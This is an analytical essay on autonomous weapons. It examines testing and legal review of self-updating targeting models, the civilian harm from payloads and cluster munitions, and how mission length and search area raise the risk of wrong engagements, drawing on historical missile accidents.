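Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, says that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. The campaign group Article 36 argues that people lose predictability if they do not sufficiently understand a system. This is too strong for a fixed network that stays within the conditions of its tests, because its record can be a good guide even if nobody understands how it works. The argument is more convincing once conditions change. For example, knowing that a classifier relies on the background would give people a reason to distrust it in a new landscape that its test score alone would not.

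It is not settled how predictable or understandable a weapon needs to be, and UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* says it is unclear how anyone could measure or enforce suitable thresholds. Software that explains its own outputs would be of limited use during an attack because, as Hua notes, its explanations are generally simplified and take time to produce and understand.

### What 300 successful trials prove

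Suppose that testers put a weapon through 300 independent trials, each a full practice mission, and see no wrong engagement. If the true probability of failure per mission is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^300

A weapon that fails in 1% of missions would get through 300 independent trials without a failure just under 5% of the time. After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A weapon that failed once in 200 missions would pass the same test 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate above p at this confidence level takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so 3,000 for 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble real missions and be independent of each other, and 300 flights over the same range in the same weather are hardly independent.

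The result applies to a single version of the model. The trials may still be relevant after a small update, but even a small update can greatly change how the model treats some inputs. To regain the same assurance without relying on the old results, testers need another 300 trials. Weekly updates would require 15,600 trials a year, or 780,000 if 50 drones each learned separately. Simulators could run that many trials, but the results would be only as good as the simulation. If a weapon updates itself in flight, testers cannot try the version that will make the attack.

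Frequent retesting also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. If engineers submit 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete its 300 trials without a failure. An army that keeps testing new versions until one passes therefore needs a stricter standard than an army that tests once.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) argues that nobody can exhaustively test self-learning software. It quotes an American study that calls conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". But exhaustive testing is too high a standard, since no complex weapon with fixed software meets it either. The more serious problem is that a weapon that keeps learning may behave differently in use than it did when tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that current certification procedures are based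 on conventional systems and leave the standards for AI largely unclear.

Spacecraft engineers face a similar problem. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) predicts an intermediate stage in which engineers retrain models on the ground and send up periodic updates. Training on board "by necessity limits the amount of testing" before deployment, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, programs that keep the system within acceptable limits and detect when its performance declines. On a weapon, these programs could enforce a boundary or limit the number of shots, but they could not detect that an object labelled "tank" was a lorry without a better source of information than the weapon's classifier.

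### Legal review of a changing weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that retraining, a model update or continuous learning in the field should trigger a new review, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. Reviewing a model that developers retrain every month would be burdensome but possible, whereas reviewing a weapon that updates itself in flight would require approving versions that do not yet exist.

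The same work proposes registering each version of the sensor data with a digital fingerprint and recording which data each attack relied on. This would help investigators after a mistaken attack. It would be less useful against poisoning, because a fingerprint can show that nobody altered an image after registration, but not that the tank in it was real.

Lundgren and Wood go further and argue that deploying any weapon that can change its own internal states, and potentially its own programming, would be illegal. Besides the duty of review, they cite Article 51 of the protocol, which prohibits methods of combat that an army cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects it cannot limit. Their conclusion is too broad, because it also covers learning unrelated to targets. For example, a drone might learn in flight to compensate for a damaged propeller while its target description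 stayed fixed.

Alan Schuller proposed a test that deals better with such cases, and Hua endorses it with additions. Under this test, the weapon's compliance with the laws of war must be reasonably predictable, but behaviour irrelevant to those laws need not be. The drone with the damaged propeller could pass, but a drone that rewrote its own description of a tank probably could not, because nobody would have test results from which to predict its compliance. Hua would also have developers test each weapon with several operators, since some may trust it too much and others may override it when it is right.

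The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Trials could provide evidence that a fixed model reliably distinguishes military targets from civilian objects, even if nobody understood how it worked. A model that updates itself after deployment would lack that evidence as well as an explanation, because the trials would have tested an earlier version.

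Reviewers may have little evidence about a weapon even before it starts to learn. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, an American directive let officials waive the testing requirements, but not the legal review, when the military need was urgent. Lawyers might then have to assess the weapon without the test results they most needed.

Unpredictable updates also make it harder to assign responsibility for an unlawful attack. Hua notes that prosecutors may not be able to prove the required state of mind if nobody could have foreseen the malfunction. A commander who launches a self-updating weapon can foresee that some update might go wrong, but criminal law may require more than this general awareness.

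### Whether adaptation is worth the risk

A fixed model has risks too, because it becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. Hua goes further and argues that weapons that learn might eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do, and that human supervision could then do harm. For example, a supervisor might reject the weapon's unfamiliar choice of target and pick one that led to more civilian deaths.

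Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human players at the board game Go by playing against itself and discovered unconventional strategies. But Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games that harm no one. Learning from practice games is also closer to training before deployment than to learning in battle, so the example supports thorough training beforehand at least as well as it supports learning after deployment.

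Goodman and colleagues tested self-updating on a much simpler task, recognising rotated pictures of digits. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% accurate at 90 to 120. They then increased the rotation in steps while the system retrained itself. Retraining improved accuracy when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The evidence is thin, because they ran each set of trials only three times and the "slow" condition, at 5 to 20 degrees a step, includes the 10 degrees a step used in the "quick" one.

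An invented example shows what the choice between fixed, retrained and self-updating models depends on. Suppose each model starts with an error rate of 1%. While a model is unchanged, its error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day if conditions change slowly, or by 1 point a day if they change quickly. The fixed model stays in service for 60 days. Developers replace the retrained model every 10 days, but each version is 5 days out of date when it arrives because of testing. The self-updating model stays at 1% for an average of 50 days before a bad update raises its error rate to 30%, and people then need 5 days to notice and repair it.

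| | Average error rate, slow change | Average error rate, quick change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 4% | 31% |
| Retrained and tested between missions | 2% | 11% |
| Self-updating | 3.6% | 3.6% |

When conditions change slowly, retraining gives the lowest error rate, achieving two-thirds of the reduction from 4% to 1% that perfect adaptation would bring. When conditions change quickly, self-updating looks far better if the model can keep up, which Goodman and colleagues' system could not do in their quick condition. The self-updating model also makes most of its mistakes on a few disastrous days, which the average error rates do not show. If all copies share their updates, those days come at the same time for every weapon.

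As a compromise, Goodman and colleagues' design keeps a reserved set of parameters alongside an active set that learns. The active set replaces the reserved one only if it meets performance standards and the reserved set either fails them or does worse. A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has turned that requirement off. If the requirement is on and proper tests precede each approval, a weapon could gather experience without an untested version choosing its targets.

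Armed forces could measure most of the values assumed in the table without firing a weapon. They could record sensor data over months of missions, establish afterwards what each object was, and run all three kinds of model on the recordings in chronological order. This would show how quickly a fixed model deteriorates, how much of the lost performance retraining restores, how often a self-update does harm, and how long the harm goes unnoticed. The recordings should include planted decoys, to test for poisoning, and a return to earlier conditions, to test for forgetting. Live exercises against people trying to mislead the weapon would still be necessary, because recordings could not show how an enemy would respond to its changing behaviour.

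The case for learning during missions would be strong if fixed models lost much of their accuracy within hours and self-updates rarely did harm, even with decoys present. If accuracy took weeks to deteriorate, retraining and testing between missions would be safer. Maven's known failures support retraining, since none of them required a model that could update itself during a flight.

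## Payload type, size and number

A weapon's payload largely determines how much harm results if its software mistakes a lorry for a tank, though it does not affect whether the software makes that mistake. In the formula for damage potential, payload sets h, the harm from each wrong engagement, and M, the number of munitions. Payload also matters when the software identifies its target correctly, because a large warhead that hits a tank may kill people in nearby houses.

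### Harm per attack

Suppose that people are spread evenly over an area at 1,000 per square kilometre, which is 0.001 per square metre, and that a warhead harms everyone within a radius of r metres and nobody beyond it. The average number of people harmed is then

h = 0.001 × π × r²

A warhead with a radius of 10 metres covers about 314 square metres, so h is 0.31, or roughly one person harmed in every three attacks. A radius of 50 metres covers about 7,850 square metres, so h is 7.9. Area grows with the square of the radius, so a radius five times as large causes 25 times as much harm.

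In a real explosion, walls and cellars protect some people inside the circle, while crowding increases the number harmed. In a market with one person for every two square metres, the smaller warhead would harm about 157 people. Fragments do not stop at a fixed distance, and an explosion can also start fires that spread well beyond the circle. According to UN News (2025), the small explosives in cluster munitions cause casualties through blast, fragmentation and burning.

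The assumption that people are evenly spread causes a bigger problem for wrong engagements, because an autonomous weapon attacks objects that resemble its targets rather than random points, and many of these objects are vehicles with people in them. If it mistakes a bus carrying 40 passengers for an armoured vehicle, the small warhead harms about 40.3 people on average and the large one 47.9, or 19% more. Using the smaller warhead reduces the harm to people near the bus but does almost nothing to protect the passengers.

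### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters many small explosives, called submunitions. Each submunition has a short lethal range, but together they cover a large area. *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), by GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, gives that area for an American bomb and a Yugoslav rocket. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) gives it for a French artillery shell. The last column of the table again assumes 1,000 people per square kilometre.

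| Payload | Submunitions | Area covered (square metres) | People in that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single warhead, 10 m radius | none | 314 | 0.31 |
| Single warhead, 50 m radius | none | 7,850 | 7.9 |
| Rockeye bomb | 247 | about 4,800 | 4.8 |
| "Ogre" artillery shell | 63 | 10,000–18,000 | 10–18 |
| Orkan rocket | 288 | about 20,000 | 20 |

The Orkan rocket leaves few gaps between submunitions where people might escape. There is one submunition for about every 69 square metres on average, but the steel balls from each can kill at about ten metres, an area of 314 square metres. Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkans at Zagreb in May 1995, reportedly killing seven civilians and injuring 196. An international tribunal later found that the rocket, fired from the limit of its range, could not hit a specific target. A person, not a machine, decided to fire at a city, and the payload and the rocket's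 inaccuracy account for the harm only given that decision.

Many submunitions fail to explode when they land and can kill someone years later. No supervisor can prevent this by stopping the weapon, because the attack is already over. The later harm from one attack is roughly

later harm = n × f × c

where n is the number of submunitions, f the share that fail, and c the average number of casualties that each unexploded one causes before somebody destroys it.

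Estimates of the failure rate f vary widely. The national clearance programme in Laos assumes that 30% of American submunitions failed there, which would mean 78 million out of about 260 million. For the Falklands war of 1982, the campaign group Landmine Action compared the number dropped with the number that clearance teams found and calculated a rate of at least 9.6%. Manufacturers usually predict much lower rates. GICHD attributes the gap mainly to the difference between test ranges and battlefields. In southern Lebanon in 2006, for example, citrus and banana trees slowed many submunitions, so the firing pin did not hit the detonator hard enough, leaving submunitions that a slight movement could set off.

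The Lebanese figures also give a rough estimate of c. By December 2008, unexploded submunitions had killed or injured 217 civilians and 55 deminers, and clearance teams had destroyed 153,755 of them. Dividing casualties by submunitions destroyed gives an upper limit of just under 0.002 for c over the first two years or so, because many more submunitions were still in the ground. One salvo of 12 American MLRS rockets delivers 7,728 submunitions. At a failure rate of 9.6%, about 740 would remain unexploded and cause up to 1.3 later casualties at the Lebanese rate. At a failure rate of 30%, the salvo would cause up to 4.1. But Lebanon had a large clearance effort, and c keeps growing where clearance is slow. Submunitions dropped on Laos half a century ago still kill farmers and children.

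The balance between immediate and later harm differs from war to war. In Kosovo in 1999, cluster munitions caused at least 75 civilian casualties during attacks and more than 150 afterwards. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), the Cluster Munition Coalition counted 1,063 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by remnants. At least 927 of the total were in Ukraine, where the war continues and unexploded submunitions have had less time to cause casualties.

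Civilians made up 87% of the 2025 casualties whose status was known, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), which reports that the true casualty total is probably higher. The 2024 total was only 314, but it is not directly comparable because Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) left out military casualties, as reports of them were unreliable. All the recorded casualties that year were therefore civilians. Children made up 42% of them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025). Submunitions are small and can look like toys.

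None of these counts separates attacks by autonomous weapons from other attacks. They are evidence about the payload, and an autonomous drone that dropped the same submunitions in the same place would leave the same remnants.

### The exemption for sensor-guided submunitions

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It has 112 states parties; Lithuania became the first to leave in March 2025. The treaty's definition exempts one group of weapons whose submunitions search for their own targets, making it a rare law that ties payload size to machine targeting.

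*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes the German SMArt 155, an artillery shell that releases two submunitions above the target area. Each descends on a parachute, scanning the ground in a narrowing spiral with infrared and radar sensors. If it detects something that matches its stored target description, it fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's thin top armour. If it finds no match before reaching a set height, it destroys itself.

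A person chooses the area, and the submunition then selects which vehicle to attack within it. The US Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets. They are autonomous under the definition used here, though only for a few seconds and over a small area.

Article 2(2)(c) of the convention exempts a munition only if it meets all five of these conditions:

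- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each "is designed to detect and engage a single target object";
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out and leaves the submunition unable to fire.

The first condition limits M, the third is meant to limit h, and the last two reduce the later harm. The minimum weight in practice excludes the small bomblets that older munitions carry by the hundred, although a heavier submunition can do more damage.

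Jenzen-Jones applies the test to several weapons. All three in the table have submunitions that search for individual vehicles, but only the German shell is exempt.

| Weapon | Submunitions | Weight of each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Exempt |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Cluster munition: too many and too light |
| RBK-500 SPBE (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Cluster munition: too many |

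The cap on the number of submunitions matters most when they all have the same fault. If the sensors mistook a common type of lorry for an armoured vehicle, one CBU-105 could attack 40 lorries, while one SMArt shell could attack only two. In April 2003, American aircraft used 16 CBU-105s, carrying 640 submunitions, against Iraqi forces along a four-kilometre ridge near Kirkuk. The submunitions all selected their own targets within five minutes. The sergeant who requested the CBU-105s said that they destroyed more vehicles than 16 ordinary bombs could have.

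Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, uses the CBU-105 to argue against requiring a person to supervise every attack. In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), he points out that its 40 submunitions attack within seconds of release, so approving each attack would take 40 operators. He warns that such a rule could lead commanders to return to unguided weapons. He is right that nobody could supervise 40 submunitions in that time, but this is also a reason to limit how many a munition may carry, since the decision to release them is the last one a person makes.

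One weakness of the exemption is that its cap applies to each munition, not to each attack, so 20 SMArt shells would put as many submunitions over an area as one CBU-105. Another is that it requires a submunition to engage a single object but not to tell a tank from a bus. GICHD and Jenzen-Jones both say that older types have a limited ability to distinguish military from civilian vehicles, though newer ones do better. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. Its commander may intend to attack only armoured vehicles, but any civilian cars nearby will also match its target profile.

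The convention also does not set a maximum failure rate. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites experts who say self-destruct features reduce the number of unexploded submunitions but do not eliminate them. Israel's M85, an unguided submunition with a self-destruct fuze, failed less often in Lebanon than older types but more often than its makers had claimed.

Similar evidence about the CBU-105 comes from Yemen. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States claimed a failure rate below 1% for the weapon. Cluster Munition Coalition (2016) described photographs from separate attacks showing canisters on the ground with their submunitions still attached. Each CBU-105 holds ten canisters of four submunitions, so one failed canister is 10% of its load, and the claim could hold only if this happened less than once in every ten bombs. The failure rate cannot be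 calculated from the photographs because nobody has published how many bombs worked. Jenzen-Jones adds that submunitions still in their canister would not have armed, which should make them less dangerous than ordinary unexploded ones. The treaty's exemption does not cover the CBU-105, so its failures are evidence about the technology in general and not directly about the weapons that the treaty permits.

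The broader criticism is that sensor-guided submunitions set a precedent. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons* argues that they have accustomed governments to letting a machine choose targets by itself as long as a commander limits the area and the time. It reports no known case of a state ruling out the use of these submunitions where civilian objects could trigger an attack. It also argues that once governments accept machine targeting within a small area, they will have no clear reason to refuse it in a larger one.

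This is a fair description of the law, which leaves such judgements to commanders case by case. But the convention shows that states can also agree on a fixed limit, such as "fewer than ten", that does not depend on a commander's judgement. Article 36 itself cites the limits on the number and active life of these submunitions as existing constraints. An article in Just Security urges supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to draw inspiration from the convention. If they copy its method, they will need to add a limit on area and a standard for telling military from civilian objects, because the exemption has neither.

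### Nuclear payloads

With a nuclear warhead, h is so large that the other quantities hardly matter. At 1,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of five kilometres, an arbitrary figure that ignores fallout, contains about 78,500 people. That is 250,000 times as many as in the circle for the warhead with a 10-metre radius.

An autonomous nuclear weapon would need a failure rate of 1 in 25 million to have the same expected harm as a small armed drone that makes a wrong engagement in 1% of its missions. By the rule of thumb for testing, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 75 million realistic trials without a failure, which is more than any country could run.

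For a nuclear weapon, the approval step also has to come before the first attack, because even one wrong attack is a catastrophe and may provoke retaliation that kills far more people than the explosion. That step has to be good enough to catch a false target or false warning that looks real.

A government might still want such a weapon if it feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. The threat of an automatic response could deter the attack. But the weapon would also respond to a false alarm, such as the one Petrov dismissed in 1983.

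Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. If a person selects its target before launch, it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, even if it navigates by itself. Its distinctive risk would be that the decision to launch might be hard to reverse during a long voyage. A promise to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons would not remove this risk, because a government could keep that promise and still launch a torpedo it could not recall.

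### Smaller warheads and more attacks

Accurate weapons need less explosive, as Work argues in the CNAS paper. The paper cites the Second World War, when half of the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets, so the air force sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to make a hit likely. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less, so armies can fire fewer, with smaller warheads.

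The effect on civilians can be very large. If misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, the chance that one bomb lands within R metres is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where C is the distance within which half of the bombs fall. With a C of 1,000 metres and a warhead radius of 50 metres, each bomb has a 0.17% chance of hitting, and a 90% chance of at least one hit takes about 1,330 bombs. Allowing for overlap, their explosions would cover about 6.5 square kilometres, home to 6,500 people at the density used above. With a C of 10 metres and a warhead radius of 10 metres, each weapon has a 50% chance. Four of them would hit with 94% probability and harm at most 1.3 bystanders on average.

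Most of this gain comes from guidance, however, which doesn't require the weapon to select its own target. A GPS-guided bomb can fly just as accurately to coordinates that a person has chosen. The case for machine selection rests on Work's separate claim that AI will misidentify fewer targets. He cites an analysis that found that misidentification, mostly by people, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan.

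That figure also limits what smaller warheads can achieve. Suppose half of the harm falls on people the attacker mistook for targets, like the passengers in the bus, and half on bystanders. If smaller warheads cut the harm to bystanders by 96% and leave the rest unchanged, total harm falls by 48%. An army that then made twice as many attacks would cause 4% more harm than before.

Small munitions are likely to lead to more attacks, because they are cheaper and a drone can carry more of them. Work himself expects swarms of small, low-cost munitions, which he values partly because they help an army keep fighting for longer. The law may also permit more attacks. A commander must hold fire if a 50-metre warhead beside a block of flats would cause excessive civilian harm, but may lawfully attack the same target with a 10-metre one. Attacking nearer to civilians does not always harm more of them.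 In a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the small warhead harms 1.6 bystanders on average, compared with 7.9 for the large one in the sparser area. The danger is that commanders will order attacks they would not otherwise have made.

The evidence that this happens is suggestive. The United States sold the CBU-105 as a more reliable and discriminating weapon, on condition that buyers did not use it in populated areas. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition, the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen used cluster munitions in such areas anyway. Article 36 sees drone strikes as evidence of a willingness to accept civilian casualties even in fairly focused attacks. Neither source estimates how many attacks would have gone ahead with larger weapons.

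Total casualties depend heavily on the number of attacks. *Israeli military responsible for over 50% civilian deaths by explosive weapons* (ARY News, 2026) reports that explosive weapons of all kinds killed more than 22,600 civilians in 2025. This was 21% fewer than in 2024, largely because of ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon rather than any change in warheads. To test the claim about small warheads, researchers would need each army's number of attacks, warhead sizes and casualties per attack before and after it adopted the smaller weapons. On present evidence, a smaller warhead is clearly safer for bystanders in any one attack, but this advantage could disappear if the army attacks about twice as often.

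## Range and duration of the mission

Unlike payload, the length of the mission mainly affects how likely a wrong engagement is. A longer mission can leave the weapon acting on older information from the person who launched it, take it past more objects that it could mistake for a target, or both.

### Old information

Suppose that a ship's crew learns the position of an enemy warship and immediately launches a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. The warship can sail at 30 knots, or 30 nautical miles an hour, so by then it may be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where it was. The area of that circle is

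π × 15² ≈ 707 square nautical miles

After an hour the radius is 30 nautical miles and the area is about 2,830 square nautical miles, four times as large. Delay before launch also enlarges the area. If the report was already an hour old when the crew fired, the warship could be anywhere within about 6,360 square nautical miles when the missile arrives.

The full circle is the worst case. If the warship stays within 10 degrees of its reported course and sails at 25 to 30 knots, after half an hour it will be within an area of only 12 square nautical miles. But a captain who expects an attack will probably change course, so the crew can't rely on the smaller figure.

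Water that was empty at launch may also have a ferry in it half an hour later, and the crew's knowledge of who is crossing a bridge may be out of date within a minute. The reason for the attack can also lapse, for instance if a ceasefire begins while the missile is in the air.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy faced this problem with an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile entered service on surface ships in 1982, flew at three-quarters of the speed of sound and used a radar seeker to home in on a ship at the end of its flight. At that speed, it would take about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles.

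No sensor on the launching ship could identify a target at such a distance or correct the missile's course. According to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an account on the naval history blog Naval Gazing that draws largely on a book by Norman Friedman, the navy tried to compensate by combining reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, and estimating where each ship had gone since the last report. This cut the usual delay between sensor and launching ship from several hours to less than one.

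The remaining uncertainty was large, so the missile flew a search pattern around the target's expected position. This used fuel and cut the missile's effective range from about 450 nautical miles to 250. Searching more sea to make up for old information reduced the risk of missing the target but increased the risk of coming across other ships. Planners tried to route the missile away from merchant vessels. It could also detect the type of radar its intended target carried, but only if that radar was on.

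In a simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles (12%) hit the intended ship, while the navy had wanted 90%. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships, and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. Naval Gazing describes the result as respectable because half of the missiles hit an enemy ship. A commander might well be content to hit a different enemy warship, but about one hit in ten was on a neutral ship. The account does not give the number of neutral ships in the simulated area, and the share could have been much higher in a busy strait.

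The navy withdrew the missile after a fairly short time in service. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes this to the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away and to the distance a fast ship could cover during the missile's slow flight. Naval Gazing adds that the navy quickly discarded it once the Cold War ended. Neither account gives danger to neutral ships as the deciding reason, so the withdrawal shows that outdated information about a target's position made the missile less useful, not that the navy judged it too hazardous. The navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land, which are mostly stationary.

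Newer missiles can receive updates in flight. TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* describes an American weapon that gets them over a data link, then searches with an infrared seeker and classifies ships by itself near the target. If the link works and delivers its last update five minutes before the missile arrives, a 30-knot ship can be anywhere in about 20 square nautical miles instead of 707.

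### How a longer search adds mistakes

The second effect would occur even if nothing moved. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) analysed single-use munitions that search a wide area and attack whatever their software recognises as a target.

Suppose an area contains F false targets and T valid targets per square kilometre, and the weapon attacks each false target it encounters with probability a and each valid one with probability b. On average, it then makes Fa wrong attacks and Tb correct attacks per square kilometre searched.

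A single-use weapon stops searching when it attacks. It can therefore attack a false target in a given patch of ground only if it has reached that patch without attacking anything else. If valid and false targets are scattered at random, the chance that it has searched an area x without attacking is exp(−(Fa + Tb)x). Multiplying this by Fa and adding up the results over the whole area A gives the chance that the weapon attacks a false target:

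[Fa / (Fa + Tb)] × [1 − exp(−(Fa + Tb)A)]

The first bracket is the share of attacks that are wrong, and the second is the chance that the weapon attacks anything. Jacques gives the matching formula for valid targets. The formula for false targets follows from the more general equations in Kish's *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (2005), a doctoral dissertation at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, where Jacques taught.

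The table shows the chance of a wrong engagement, assuming one false target per 10 square kilometres, a 5% chance of attacking each false target, and an 80% chance of attacking each valid one.

| Valid targets in the area | 10 km² searched | 111 km² searched | 222 km² searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 km² | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| One per 100 km² | 5% | 29% | 36% |
| None | 5% | 43% | 67% |

The presence of valid targets has little effect on the risk of a wrong attack in a short search, but a large effect in a long one. Where valid targets are common, the weapon soon finds one and destroys itself in the attack, so extra range adds almost no risk. If they have all left, the search ends only when the weapon attacks the wrong target or runs out of fuel, and the chance of a wrong attack keeps rising towards 100% as the search continues.

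The two effects of a long mission therefore make each other worse. A long flight gives the intended target time to leave, and the weapon's remaining range is most dangerous once the target has left.

The cancelled Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, shows how much ground a small weapon might cover. This 45-kilogram American munition used a laser to compare the shapes of objects with stored descriptions of targets. It could search for up to 30 minutes at about 370 kilometres an hour, flying 185 kilometres in that time. Assuming its sensor covered a strip 600 metres wide, it would search 111 square kilometres. If that area held no valid targets, it would have the 43% chance in the table, and an extra half hour of fuel would raise this to 67%. The target densities and error rates are invented, so these percentages are not an estimate of how LOCAAS would have performed.

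Area is also only a rough measure of the number of false targets, because their density varies from place to place. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks from a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than from one looking for a command van near a highway intersection. In practice, false targets also cluster along roads and in towns, so a detour of a few kilometres over a road or town could expose a weapon to more of them than an extra half hour over open country.

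### Several munitions over the same ground

Dividing a search among several munitions lowers each one's chance of a wrong attack but can raise the expected number of wrong attacks overall. Suppose that two munitions each search half of the 222 square kilometres, and that there are no valid targets. Each has a 43% chance of a wrong attack. The chance of at least one wrong attack is still 67%, but the expected number rises from 0.67 to 0.85, because a mistake in one half no longer ends the search of the other.

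If two munitions follow the same path, the second is more likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, some harder to distinguish from valid targets than others. A munition attacks 10% of false targets on average, but it attacks 14.5% of those that an earlier munition mistook for valid targets, because these probably belong to the more deceptive types.

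He also simulated pairs in which neither munition could attack until the other had confirmed the target. This raised the chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38% in one case where false attacks were common, but lowered it from 72% to 70% where they were rare and the warhead was highly lethal. These results assume that the two munitions make mistakes independently, which his own example gives reason to doubt, but confirmation could still help a great deal. In the table's worst case, independent confirmation would reduce the 67% to about 5%, or to about 8% if the second munition were 1.45 times as likely to err on objects the first had misidentified, as in his example.

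### The end of the flight

Armies have their own reason to avoid false targets, since a single-use munition that hits a lorry can no longer hit a tank. A munition searching 50 square kilometres for one target might have an 80% chance of recognising it and an 80% chance of then destroying it. Jacques's formula gives that munition a 62% chance of success if it makes one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres searched, 50% at one per 100, and 13% at one per 10.

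The incentive to be selective weakens as the flight goes on. Attacking a doubtful object early in the search may waste the chance to find the real target later, but by the last minute little of that chance remains. Kish worked out the best attack threshold for a weapon that has one warhead and whose designers care only about hitting the target. If the search speed is steady and false targets are evenly spread, the weapon should become steadily less selective until, near the end, it attacks every object it encounters. He calls this a "go for broke" tactic.

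This result is mathematical, and there is no evidence that any army has programmed a weapon this way. It shows what can go wrong if designers reward hits without penalizing wrong attacks. Hitting a bus is just as harmful in the last minute of the mission as in the first, so a threshold based on the harm from a wrong attack would not fall merely because fuel was running out.

Kish proposes capping the chance of attacking any false target. In his example, when false targets are sparse, the weapon still becomes less selective towards the end of the mission, though the change is smaller under a strict cap. A commander in the example wants a better than 50% chance of attacking the target and a less than 30% chance of attacking anything else. No threshold setting achieves both, even with unlimited warheads. The commander would have to accept more risk to bystanders, a lower chance of success, or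 a different weapon.

Jacques and Kish both assume that objects stay still, whereas a real weapon may encounter the same lorry twice or find heavy traffic on a road that was empty at launch. Kish also notes that false targets can be decoys or objects of little value as well as civilians, so only some of the mistaken attacks in the model would kill anyone.

### Two accidents at sea

Anti-ship missiles have hit civilian vessels during exercises. On 12 December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old hulk off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman* reports that the missile's guidance system instead locked on to an Indian merchant ship, the Jagvivek. The missile struck the ship's superstructure and killed a crewman.

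The navy had warned ships to stay out of several thousand square miles of ocean. It said in the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) that the freighter was inside that area and had caused the missile to be "diverted". The captain said he was following a course the navy had given him and had been told 40 minutes before the strike that he was out of danger. Navy officials could not confirm his account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *News from Dec. 14, 1988* (1988).

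Whoever was right about the ship's position, the safety of the exercise depended on keeping other ships away from the hulk. The navy's information about the area was evidently wrong or out of date when the missile began searching for a target. This happened even though the U.S. Naval Institute describes the Harpoon as a short-range missile, with an initial range of 30 miles.

The second accident began with an unintended launch on 1 July 2016, while a Taiwanese corvette was rehearsing for an exercise in harbour at Kaohsiung. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports the findings of the defence ministry's investigation. A petty officer connected four missiles to the firing system, although only two had safety devices installed. His supervisor had misunderstood the orders and left the room. The petty officer went through the launch procedure alone and accidentally pressed the button,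 firing a supersonic Hsiung Feng III.

An unnamed ministry source told Defense News (2016) that he had given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. No enemy ship was there, but a fishing boat was in the area. CSIS's *Hsiung Feng III* quotes a Taiwanese vice admiral as saying that the missile's targeting system tracked the boat and hit it directly. The strike killed the captain and injured three crew members. According to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwanese Navy Missile Misfire Hits Fishing Boat* (2016), the missile went through the boat's superstructure without detonating.

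Human error caused the launch, but the seeker was probably why the misfire killed someone. A missile that only flew to the simulated position would most likely have fallen into the sea. The case resembles the bottom row of the table, where there are no valid targets and the weapon attacks the first false target it accepts. The boat's carbon-fibre hull reflected little radar, and the ministry source was surprised that the missile had hit it.

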